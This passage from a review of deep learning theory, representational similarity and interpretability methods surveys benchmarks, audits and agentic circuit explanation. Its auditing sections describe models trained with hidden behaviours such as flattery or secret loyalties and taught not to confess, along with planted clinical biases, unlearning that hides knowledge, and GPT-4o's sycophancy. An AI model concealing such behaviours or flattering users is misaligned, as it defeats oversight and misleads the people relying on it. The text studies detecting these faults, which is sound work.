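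They also measured each component's curvature, or how fast the predictions change as its weights move, in 154 snapshots from training. When a component's curvature changed, the effect of removing it tended to change too, with a typical correlation of 0.51. But comparing a component's curvature with the average trend for the whole model gave a correlation of 0.50, so most of the agreement was not specific to the component.

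Another result does more to weaken the theory's claim to add something new. In the region where predictions stay the same, curvature alone accounted for almost the entire estimate, with a correction of about 0.03% at one setting, and researchers could measure curvature long before anyone applied singular learning theory to neural networks. The estimate also kept growing as the sampler's preference for low loss increased, instead of settling at one value of λ. Ji and colleagues studied only one model and one artificial task, so the extra geometry may matter elsewhere. On current evidence, the coefficient is useful for finding moments in training to examine more closely, but its numerical value for a language model means little.

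### Learning mechanics

The April 2026 paper by Simon and colleagues, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, treats singular learning theory as one of several approaches to the same goal. Their name for that goal is learning mechanics, a mathematical theory of how training changes a network. They want it to predict averages accurately instead of guaranteeing worst cases, as formal verification does. They present five bodies of evidence that such a theory is emerging, each with a counterpart in physics:

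| Evidence | Example | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that theorists can solve exactly | Linear networks | A mass on a spring |
| Simplifying limits | Infinite width | A gas of infinitely many particles |
| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws | Kepler's laws of planetary motion |
| Theories of hyperparameters | µP | The number that predicts when a flow becomes turbulent |
| Behaviour shared by many systems | Similar representations in different models | Magnets and fluids that behave alike near a phase transition |

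One of the empirical laws concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. If the loss is a parabola with curvature k, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηk. With η = 0.1 and k = 19, the factor is −0.9, and the weights swing back and forth but approach the minimum. With k = 21 it is −1.1, and they move further away at each step. The limit for stable training is a curvature of 2/η, or 20 here. When researchers train networks on the full dataset at every step, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. Theorists can now explain why it stops rising. Once the weights begin to oscillate, the loss is no longer shaped like a parabola, and the oscillation pushes them towards flatter regions. But theorists have no quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

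After training, the strongest directions in a network's first-layer weights are often close to the input directions to which its output is most sensitive on average. This rule cannot predict before training which features a network will learn, because it depends on the sensitivity of the trained network. It does not yet have a complete theoretical explanation.

Physicists had Kepler's laws before Newton explained them, and Simon and colleagues expect deep learning to develop in the same way. The comparison is a reason to collect regularities, but it cannot show that each one has a simple explanation. It is also inexact, because physicists had to discover the underlying laws, whereas deep learning researchers already know the equations of training but not the large-scale behaviour that follows from them. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic commentary by a researcher in the area,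 makes this point.

### Scaling laws and what they leave out

Scaling laws are the best-known empirical regularities in deep learning. Within a family of models, the loss falls as a power of the amount of computation, data or parameters. If the exponent is 0.1, ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.1, or about 0.79. Researchers have proposed that the exponent comes from the dimension of the data, from superposition, or from power laws in the tasks. No theory yet reliably predicts it for realistic data and models.

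*Thoughts on learning mechanics* describes one possible explanation, which is that a smooth curve may consist of many small jumps, each of them a newly learned ability. The linear network shows how this could work. Suppose that the data contain a long list of patterns whose strengths are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. The time needed to learn a pattern is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns the kth pattern at a time roughly proportional to k. After it has learned the first K patterns, the remaining loss is

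½ × (1/(K + 1)² + 1/(K + 2)² + …) ≈ 1/2K.

Doubling the training time therefore roughly halves the loss. If the strengths of the patterns fell as 1/k² instead, the loss would shrink roughly as the training time to the power −1.5, because the exponent depends on how quickly the strengths fall.

The calculation also illustrates the main objection to the programme. It uses only the strengths of the patterns, so a network that learned chess openings and one that learned French verbs would have the same loss curve if their patterns had the same strengths. Someone with a perfect theory of the curve would know how many patterns a model had learned, but not what they were. *Quick paper review* argues that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm inside any particular network, and so cannot be used to audit one. The review accepts that there may be some theory of deep learning,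 but doubts that it will be as broad or useful as the title of the paper under review suggests.

Simon and colleagues agree that their theory will be too low-level to explain what a feature means, and leave that to interpretability. But they argue that theories of small parts can be useful before anyone has a theory of the whole, as µP and scaling laws already are. They also hope to test the assumptions behind interpretability. In the linear network, for example, a theorist can derive which directions the network will use instead of assuming that its features are directions.

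That reply answers the charge that the theory is useless but not the objection about particular models. Scaling laws and µP come closest to the standard for a mature method, since people use scaling laws to predict a large model's loss and µP to predict a good learning rate for it, but neither predicts the model's features. To predict those, theorists would first have to describe the structure of natural data, which is far less regular than modular addition, and agree on what counts as a feature. Simon and colleagues include both tasks among ten open problems that they expect researchers to solve within a decade.

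## Whether different networks learn the same representations

Universality is the claim that different networks trained on similar data learn the same features or circuits. Researchers have traced induction heads, the names circuit in GPT-2 small and the clock-like method for modular addition by studying particular networks. If universality holds, these explanations apply to other networks too, and work on small open models also helps to explain the largest ones. Otherwise, researchers have to study every new model from scratch.

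### Four kinds of sameness

Two networks can be the same in several ways, and people often run these together:

- *Behaviour*: they give the same output for the same input.
- *Features*: they represent the same properties of the input.
- *Geometry*: inputs that are close together in one network's activations are close together in the other's.
- *Circuits*: their components carry out the same steps.

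The two-neuron networks r and s behave the same way but have different circuits. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which networks share algorithms, from strong universality, in which they also share representations. They find better evidence for the weak form, because attention patterns and circuits recur across models.

Comparing features directly is difficult, since sparse autoencoders give different dictionaries for different seeds even on a single network. Most studies therefore compare geometry.

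### A score for similarity

A common measure is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. Researchers run the same n inputs through both networks. For each input, they list the k other inputs with the most similar activations in the first network, and make the same list for the second. The score is

average over all inputs of (number of inputs on both lists) / k.

Identical geometries score 1, and unrelated ones score about k/(n − 1).

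Suppose two networks each turn a photo into two numbers and answer "cat" if the first number is positive.

| Photo | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Black cat | (1, 0.1) | (1, 3) |
| White cat | (1, −0.1) | (1, −3) |
| Black car | (−1, 0.1) | (−1, 3) |
| White car | (−1, −0.1) | (−1, −3) |

Their answers always agree, but the black cat's nearest neighbour is the white cat in A and the black car in B. The other photos' nearest neighbours differ in the same way, so the score for k = 1 is 0.

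Another measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, defines as

CKA = ‖Cov(A, B)‖² / (‖Cov(A)‖ × ‖Cov(B)‖).

Cov is a table of how strongly pairs of activations vary together, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the table's squared entries. The measure is 0.12 for the four photos. A third measure, mean canonical correlation, is unchanged by any reversible linear transformation. It is 1 here because multiplying A's second number by 30 gives B's.

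These scores are compatible. Rescaling one weight is enough to move a linear probe for colour from network A to network B, so the networks are the same for that purpose. But searching for similar photos would give quite different results with A's activations than with B's.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. Photos and captions are like shadows of the same events, so good models of either might arrive at the same representation.

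Their evidence includes a comparison of 78 vision models, in which those that did well on many tasks were more alike than those that did badly. They also compared vision models with language models, using images and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model predicted text, the more often the captions it placed close together belonged to images that a vision model also placed close together. Earlier researchers had joined the first layers of one vision network to the last layers of another through a simple trained layer. The combined network still performed well, although one half had learned from photos of objects and the other from photos of places.

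The highest score between language and vision was 0.16, so fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours matched (k = 10), although chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

They give three reasons to expect convergence: few representations can serve many tasks at once, larger models can get closer to the best one, and training favours simple solutions. For one family of training methods, they also derive what the models converge to. These methods teach a network to tell things that occur near each other from things that do not. With enough data, the representations f(a) and f(b) satisfy

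f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant.

If a and b each occur 10% of the time and occur together 2% of the time, the logarithm is log 2, or 0.69. If they were independent, it would be 0. If every event has exactly one photo and one caption, photos occur together as often as their captions do, so both kinds of model end up with the same dot products. But real photos have many possible captions, and no photo conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept that models cannot fully converge if their data contain different information.

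### Measuring convergence again

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger models can score as more similar for reasons unrelated to what they learned. The CKA of two unrelated representations rises with the number of activations per input. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, and repeated the whole analysis many times. They then counted only similarity above the 95th percentile of the shuffled runs.

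After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by nearest neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The paper concludes that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. The original test looked for 10 neighbours among 1,024 pairs of images and captions. If such a small collection has only a few cars, both models will pick them as each other's neighbours. In a collection of millions, a vision model may pick cars in the same pose while a language model picks captions about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score between language and vision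 models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while two language models or two vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The score between language and vision models held steady only when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection.

They also tried longer captions, in case short ones left out too much. Agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words. At that length, CKA between language and vision models was 83–92% of its value between two vision models. A stricter measure, which compares the ranking of all distances, reached only 51–58%.

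Two studies from November 2026 show that the results depend heavily on the captions. Koepke and colleagues had found that newer language models no longer followed the original trend on reasoning benchmarks. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) recovered the trend with careful, detailed captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and similarity to a vision model was 0.66 with these captions, 0.59 after a model had cut them to a tenth of their length, and 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions. Similarity did not correlate significantly with skill at school mathematics. But Herbst and colleagues again looked for 10 neighbours among 1,024 pairs, so the objection about fine detail still applies.

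Kutlu treats the wording of a single caption as measurement noise. If a scene's average representation in a language model has a CKA of 0.4 with a vision model's, and single captions have a reliability of 0.5, the CKA measured from single captions is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A sentence encoder with 22 million parameters beat every 7-billion-parameter model on single captions, but it fell behind the Pythia models on a set of video clips once Kutlu corrected for this noise.

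Agreement between networks would not prove that they have captured reality. Cows and grass often appear together in both photos and captions, so two models could place them close together for that reason alone. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly objects that anyone relying on the hypothesis risks mistaking spurious correlation for representation.

Comparisons between language models are encouraging, and they matter more to interpretability researchers, who mostly want to apply findings from one language model to another. Koepke and colleagues compared how six language models arrange descriptions of the same kind of object, and the rankings of distances had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, even across model families.

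### When equal outputs imply equal representations

Under certain assumptions, mathematicians can prove that two models have matching representations. Such results are called identifiability theorems. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, give a version that covers language models. Let f(x) be the model's final vector for a text x, and g(y) the vector it uses to score token y. For any token y and a fixed reference token y₀,

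log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

If a second model, with vectors f′ and g′, gives every token the same probability, then

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

In one dimension, if g(y) − g(y₀) is 2 and g′(y) − g′(y₀) is 4, then f(x) must be twice f′(x) for every text. In more dimensions, the equations for enough different tokens give

f(x) = A f′(x),

where A is a reversible table of weights that is the same for every text.

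The theorem assumes that the models agree exactly on every token for every text, that their final vectors have the same number of dimensions, and that the vectors for texts and tokens each span the whole space. The last condition is easy to meet when there are 50,000 tokens and about a thousand dimensions. *All or None* (2024) relaxes the conditions on dimension and span by using a looser definition of equivalence.

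Even when the theorem applies, it covers only the final vectors, so earlier layers can differ, as r and s do. The table A can also stretch some directions, so a vector's nearest neighbours may differ between the models, as they do in the two networks that classify cats and cars. But a linear probe on one model's final vectors always has an exact counterpart on the other's.

Separately trained models never produce exactly the same probabilities, and similar probabilities guarantee much less about their representations than identical ones would. The usual measure of the difference between two models' probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of their ratio. Nielsen and colleagues prove that it can be arbitrarily small while the representations remain far from any linear match. When they made the label vectors six times longer in one simulated pair,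 the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation stayed at about 0.001. Both models then gave almost all the probability to the same labels. Their probabilities for the very unlikely labels still differed, which hardly affects the divergence but does affect where the vectors lie.

Two networks trained on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional final vectors showed something similar. Their test losses were almost equal, 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. In one network trucks lay between cars and ships, and in the other between cars and horses. Networks can therefore perform almost equally well without learning matching representations. The result is weaker evidence about networks with nearly equal outputs, because the divergence between these two was about 1.1, almost as large as their losses.

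Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove that representations do have to be similar if the models' raw scores for all tokens are close. A small KL divergence ensures this only weakly. If τ is the lowest probability that either model gives any token, then

(squared distance between scores) ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence.

For τ = 10⁻¹⁰, the factor is about 2 × 10¹³, so the bound is useless in practice. This matters for distillation, in which developers train a small model (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher), usually by minimising KL divergence. In experiments on images, students trained this way could match the teacher's predictions but lose concepts that a linear probe could detect in the teacher. Training students to match the teacher's raw scores preserved these concepts better. An explanation of a large model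 may therefore fail for a distilled copy that gives nearly the same answers.

### Geometry that follows from the data

If the data's structure determines the geometry, researchers can predict the geometry without comparing networks. For example, the right-hand side of the formula from Huh and colleagues might be 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have exactly these dot products, so the four seasons would lie on a circle.

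Weekdays and months work the same way if the chance of two of them occurring together depends only on how far apart they are in the cycle. An exact fit may need several circles, but one usually dominates. This would explain the loop of weekdays in language models. In an example with real data, Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in small photos, and compared this with the arrangement of colours in language models. Both roughly matched human judgements of which colours look alike.

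Another prediction is that a network that models a hidden Markov process well should track the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Suppose a machine is in state A or B, and prints 1 with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. After each symbol, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9. An observer who starts out considering A and B equally likely and sees a 1 should believe with probability 0.8 that the machine was in A, and so with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 that it is in A for the next symbol. After a second 1, this rises to 0.84. The best prediction of the next symbol depends only on this probability.

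When a process has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the possible points may form a fractal. In 2024 Adam Shai and others trained a small transformer on such a process and recovered the predicted fractal from its residual stream with a linear map. The result is strong because the fractal's shape follows from the data alone. But the researchers knew the process that generated their data, and nobody can list the hidden states behind ordinary text.

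### Fractured entangled representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of networks that produce the same output in different ways. It uses networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing which ones should have offspring. A small network draws each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Each hidden neuron's activations can also be displayed as a picture.

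Kumar and colleagues took a network that draws a skull and had been produced by selective breeding. They gave a network of the same design random weights and trained it by gradient descent until it drew practically the same skull. In the bred network, the left and right halves of the skull share the same neurons from early on, and some neurons correspond to the eyes or mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing any weight distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because information about one concept is split into unconnected pieces, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect each other. The disorder remained when they examined other directions in the network's activations instead of single neurons.

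Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same fault. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had learned to add separately for different objects. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but they point out that it may have learned either one general method or just more special cases.

The skull is good evidence that behaviour does not determine a network's internal structure, but weak evidence about language models. A network that draws one picture gains little from encoding the fact that skulls are symmetric, whereas a language model that learned addition separately for every kind of object would waste much of its capacity. Huh and colleagues' argument about tasks applies here too, because each extra task or example leaves fewer representations that satisfy them all. Weight decay also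 helped the network that grokked modular addition replace its memorised answers with a single method. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might unify the representation, and leave this for future experiments. The comparison with the bred network is also uneven, because that network descends from pictures that people picked, and people like symmetry.

Later experiments suggest that gradient descent is only part of the cause. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds well-organised solutions when a network's depth and connectivity fall within a narrow range. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated the breeding with AI models in place of people. The resulting skull network was much less fractured than the trained one, but it had no neat controls for the eyes or mouth.

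To test whether a language model adds pencils and chickens with the same mechanism, researchers could find the components it uses to add pencils and delete them while it adds chickens. If it still adds the chickens correctly, it has either a separate mechanism for them or a backup. If it fails at both sums but can still do other tasks, the two sums share a mechanism.

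## Why understanding lags behind the models

People who call interpretability, formal verification and the theory of learned representations immature usually give four reasons. Researchers rarely know the true explanation of a network in advance, so they cannot easily test whether a method has found it. Methods that work on small networks need too much computation or become too inaccurate on large ones. Companies release new models before anyone has finished studying the old ones. More people and money go into building models than into explaining them. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the resulting difference between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

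### Scoring methods against known answers

The lack of known answers is mainly a problem for interpretability, because someone who proposes a circuit usually has no true circuit to compare it with. By contrast, anyone can check a verifier's counterexample by running the network on it, and theorists can check a prediction about training by training a network.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that works around part of this problem. It covers four tasks, including arithmetic and the sentences about Mary and John. For each prompt it supplies a second prompt, usually with a different answer. A researcher submits circuits of several sizes, and a program patches everything outside each circuit with activations from the second prompt. The score depends on the gap between the model's scores for the two answers:

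f = (gap with the circuit − gap with no circuit) / (gap with the full model − gap with no circuit)

If the gap is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything patched and 3 with the circuit, f is 0.75. A circuit that leaves out a component working against the right answer might have a gap of 5 and an f of 1.25. One of the benchmark's two measures gives a higher score for this, because it is designed to find components that help. The other measures how closely the circuit matches the model, so it counts the result as an error of 0.25. Mueller and colleagues call f faithfulness, but it measures only behavioural faithfulness.

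The best circuit methods were the gradient shortcut and methods that learn which connections to keep. A separate track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. On that track, a supervised method trained on interventions did best, and SAE features did no better than the model's own activations. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a later competition on the benchmark, nonlinear methods substantially improved the scores for finding variables. But Sutter and colleagues showed that a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map can match almost any algorithm to any network, so the higher scores may reflect the flexibility of the map rather than success in finding where the model stores the variable.

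These scores still compare a circuit with the model's behaviour, not with a true circuit. Researchers plant true circuits by writing a short program, such as one that counts how often a letter has appeared, and compiling it into a transformer. They then train another transformer to use the same components for the same steps, so that its weights look more like those of an ordinary model. Mueller and colleagues included one planted circuit, for the names task, and a benchmark from June 2026 has 84. Those 84 circuits average only two components each, so a method that recovers them may still fail on a behaviour that involves hundreds.

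Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn have argued that interpretability researchers are still working out their goals and need room to explore without fixed benchmarks. In *Methodological disaster zone*, his notes to a rap he wrote about the field in June 2026, Potts replies that without benchmarks, popular groups get attention whatever they do, while people with unusual ideas have no way to show that those ideas work. He accepts that benchmarks can keep people refining old ideas. But he helped to build one in a few months on very little money, and a large company could afford a new one every week.

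### Looking for planted behaviours

An audit tests something closer to what companies need. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another tries to find it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes an audit in which several teams found the flaw. Some of them used interpretability tools productively, though they may have been able to find it without them.

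In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much each tool adds. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They then trained all 56, by one of two methods, not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right.

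With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It has a second model write many openings of texts, which the target then continues outside the usual chat format. Tools that use internals did worse. On the models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the success rates were:

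| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 40.2% |
| Chat and one tool that uses internals (average of five) | 46.9% |
| Chat and text completion with a second model | 86.6% |

Tools that use a model's internals made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any kind of model, and steering towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

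Two features of the test favour methods that only read text. First, Sheshadri and colleagues had checked that every model shows its behaviour in scenarios designed to bring it out, so enough varied prompts were likely to expose it. A flaw that appears only in circumstances nobody thinks to simulate would be much harder to find by prompting. Second, the agent often failed to benefit from tools that gave accurate clues when tested by themselves, because it used them too little, could not separate the clues from noise, or did not turn them into a guess. A stronger investigator might get more from the same tools.

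*How to train your model organism* (2026) gives another reason to treat audit scores with caution. It describes models for clinical use with planted biases about race, gender or age. Auditors using only text found the racial biases most often and the age biases least often. Their success closely tracked how often a model expressed its bias in words (rank correlation 0.79), so this kind of audit measures, in large part, how readily a model reveals its bias.

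Some evidence also favours looking inside models. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also studied models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helps to show how. Those models could have passed a question-and-answer safety test. However, an outside auditor may not have the earlier version of a model for comparison.

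### Claims that others can check

Even published explanations can be hard to compare. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies whose explanations of one mechanism conflicted until a third study found both partly right. The two could not be compared because their methods differed. Even small differences in method can have this effect. In activation patching, for instance, measuring the change in a token's probability instead of its raw score can change how components rank in importance.

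Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can attach replications, failed attempts and criticisms to a paper at any time. Useful habits such as running every method on a random network, reporting the cases where it fails and testing its claims by intervention would become guidelines. Auditors would also trace which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. The proposal follows biology, where researchers agreed on the minimum that a report of a gene-expression experiment must contain.

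Heap and colleagues' work on random transformers suggests that following such guidelines would catch real mistakes, since a random network was enough to reveal a flaw in a popular score. But the proposal is untested, and it relies on people spending time on other people's results. Lan and colleagues also warn that a completed checklist can give a false sense of rigour. A group called Second Look Research has begun replicating interpretability studies, but there seems to be no published figure for how many of the field's findings replicate.

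### Cost and accuracy at larger sizes

Potts estimates that training one well-known set of SAEs, which Google built for its Gemma models, would cost $210,000–350,000 at cloud prices, not counting the cost of running Gemma or storing its activations. The training took about a fifth of the computation used for GPT-3, or some 175,000 hours on a single AI chip, at $1.20 to $2.00 an hour. A university group could hardly afford this for every new model, but a large AI company could.

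Accuracy is the harder problem. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations at one layer, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. This was hard to see in earlier papers because they reported the rise in loss on an ordinary scale, where a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0 but undoes far more training. Nanda agreed with Bushnaq but noted that the right curve for converting loss into computation is hard to find. Parameter decomposition, a newer method, also lost accuracy when applied to a model with only 67 million weights.

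A large model may also be too big for people to understand. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that researchers want a highly detailed description of a huge model that is also short enough for people to grasp, and that a terabyte of weights may have no such description. This is a good argument against a single summary of a whole model, but a weaker one against an account of one behaviour or an explanation meant for a computer program to use, like those ARC is looking for.

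The gap is even larger for formal verification, since the language models in use are thousands of times bigger than any network verifiers have handled. Some other methods scale well, but they leave most of the mechanism unexplained. Linear probes and steering vectors take little compute on models of any size, and µP is designed to transfer results from small networks to large ones.

### What 0.01% could count

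In October 2026, in response to Cammarata's essay on neurons, ARC's vice-president of research, Jacob Hilton, put a number on the gap. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, he wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. As reported, the percentage has no unit, and the result depends almost entirely on what it counts:

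| What to count | Share |
|---|---|
| Neuron poles with one main job, by Cammarata's estimate | about 90% |
| SAE features found in Claude 3 Sonnet, if it has a billion | about 3% |
| Circuits traced, if researchers know 100 and a model has a million | 0.01% |
| Weights in the model that parameter decomposition split up, relative to a trillion | 0.007% |

The figure of a billion comes from Amodei, who thinks even a small model may contain that many concepts or more. He expects millions of circuits, so a million is a cautious figure. The 100 is only an illustration.

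Hilton and Cammarata could therefore both be right. A neuron's description is like the meaning of a word in a foreign text, and a person can know most of the words and still not follow the argument. If "understand" means having an account of how the parts together produce the model's behaviour, 0.01% is a plausible order of magnitude, but it is still an impression. To measure it, somebody would have to fix a list of behaviours, collect explanations of them, and count how many correctly predict the effects of new interventions.

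### Older models and missing figures on money

Nobody seems to have measured how far studies lag behind models, but the age of the models in benchmarks gives a rough indication. Mueller and colleagues published a benchmark in April 2025 in which three of the four public models dated from 2024 and the other, GPT-2 small, from 2019. Sheshadri and colleagues used a 2024 model in February 2026. GPT-2 small's age limits what researchers can learn from it. It gets 92% of the names task right, but at most 10% of the arithmetic and 6% of the multiple-choice questions, so it has no mechanism worth studying for most of the tasks people now use models for.

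Researchers can choose newer models, though. In November 2026 Tigges and colleagues described the neurons of a recent Qwen model, and Anthropic has examined its own models before release. A slow study also keeps most of its value if its findings apply to later models. The evidence for this universality is encouraging among similar language models, but testingthewaters points out that no outsider knows how far it extends to the architectures that companies keep secret. The theory of learned representations is least affected by new releases, because a result about how training scales with width still applies when a company releases a new model.

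Reliable totals for the people or money in any of the three fields do not seem to exist either. Goodfire, one of the few companies devoted to interpretability, raised $150 million in a single round, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026). Amodei writes that interpretability gets less attention than the constant release of models, and urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on it. His claim about attention is very likely true, but he runs one of the companies that release models and was recruiting for its interpretability team.

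It is less clear that a lack of money holds the work back. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* compares interpretability with neuroscience. Neuroscientists cannot record every neuron in a brain, yet they know more about brains than AI researchers know about their models. Neuroscience is much older and has had far more funding, which supports the idea that funding is the constraint. But the comparison also suggests that the problem is hard, since AI researchers know less despite having perfect access to their models.

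More money can also fund the wrong research. Potts says the field was nearly synonymous with SAEs from May 2024 to March 2025, although no record of practical successes justified dropping other approaches. He adds that negative results from outsiders changed few minds until influential supporters of SAEs began to report them too. If he is right, doubling the budget in those months would mostly have funded more work on SAEs.

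### Replies to the sceptics

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) compares the field with biology to answer the claim that understanding is impossible. Potts argues that biologists are not discouraged, and that networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. The comparison supports trying, but it does not show that short explanations exist, since people build the training procedure but do not design the network it produces.

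Potts's reply to the claim that interpretability never improves models is stronger, because it rests on examples. In 2013, researchers looked inside an image classifier and used what they saw to design a better one. The discovery of induction heads helped other researchers improve an alternative to the transformer. Studies of how models represent word position led to the methods that let models read very long texts. Some of these examples count as interpretability only in a loose sense, which Potts acknowledges when he includes informal analysis.

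Potts concedes the point on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users to an extreme degree, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody analysed the model's internal circuits to do this. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams trying to provoke bad behaviour, and invest in interpretability for when such tests stop working.

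The steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a better example than any he had in August 2025, because it showed that a reassuring test result was unreliable. But it is only one example, and the model had already mentioned its suspicions in text.

### Amodei's target for 2027

In the same 2025 essay, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He described this as a race against advances in AI, which he thought might match a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as soon as 2026 or 2027. He also bet that within 5 to 10 years interpretability would work like a medical scan, finding lies, power-seeking and other faults even in very advanced models.

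In December 2026 the public evidence is well short of the goal. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, a small model using open tools that examine internals found fewer than half of the planted behaviours, even where those tools helped most, and it did better with simpler tools. Anthropic may have better tools that it has not published. But its interpretability team has just given more weight to problems it can help with in the next 18 months, which would be an odd choice if a reliable general scan were almost ready. If "by 2027" includes all of that year, about thirteen months remain. The longer bet allows until some point between 2030 and 2035 for a scan, and nothing so far refutes it.

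To claim that a tool detects most problems, a company also needs to know how many it misses. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda's view that interpretability may well demonstrate that a model is misaligned, "but failure to do so tells us little". Researchers know how many flaws a model has only when they planted the flaws themselves, so an estimate of how many a tool misses can be reliable only to the extent that planted flaws resemble natural ones. Nanda still thinks that tools that help with the systems that come before superintelligence would be enough to justify the investment.

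### Whether AI agents can close the gap

The most optimistic reply is that the field lacked labour, which AI now supplies. Agents wrote the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested, a task that would have taken people years. Cammarata wants researchers to run experiments on networks "at agentic scale".

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the 84 planted circuits. The agent receives a circuit without a description. For each component, it looks at the activations, proposes a role, designs an intervention to test it, and starts again if the test fails. It sorts each component into one of five types and describes what the whole circuit does.

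| Model running the agent | Component types right | Description score (0 to 1) | Circuit's task right | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Always choosing the most common type would be right 44% of the time. Identifying types is also a weak test of understanding, because Qwen got two thirds of them right but understood only a quarter of the tasks. The stronger models usually proposed sensible roles but failed more often afterwards, because their tests were incomplete, their code broke, or they never reached a conclusion. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only about half of its code ran. Better programming would fix some of these failures, and newer models may already have fixed them.

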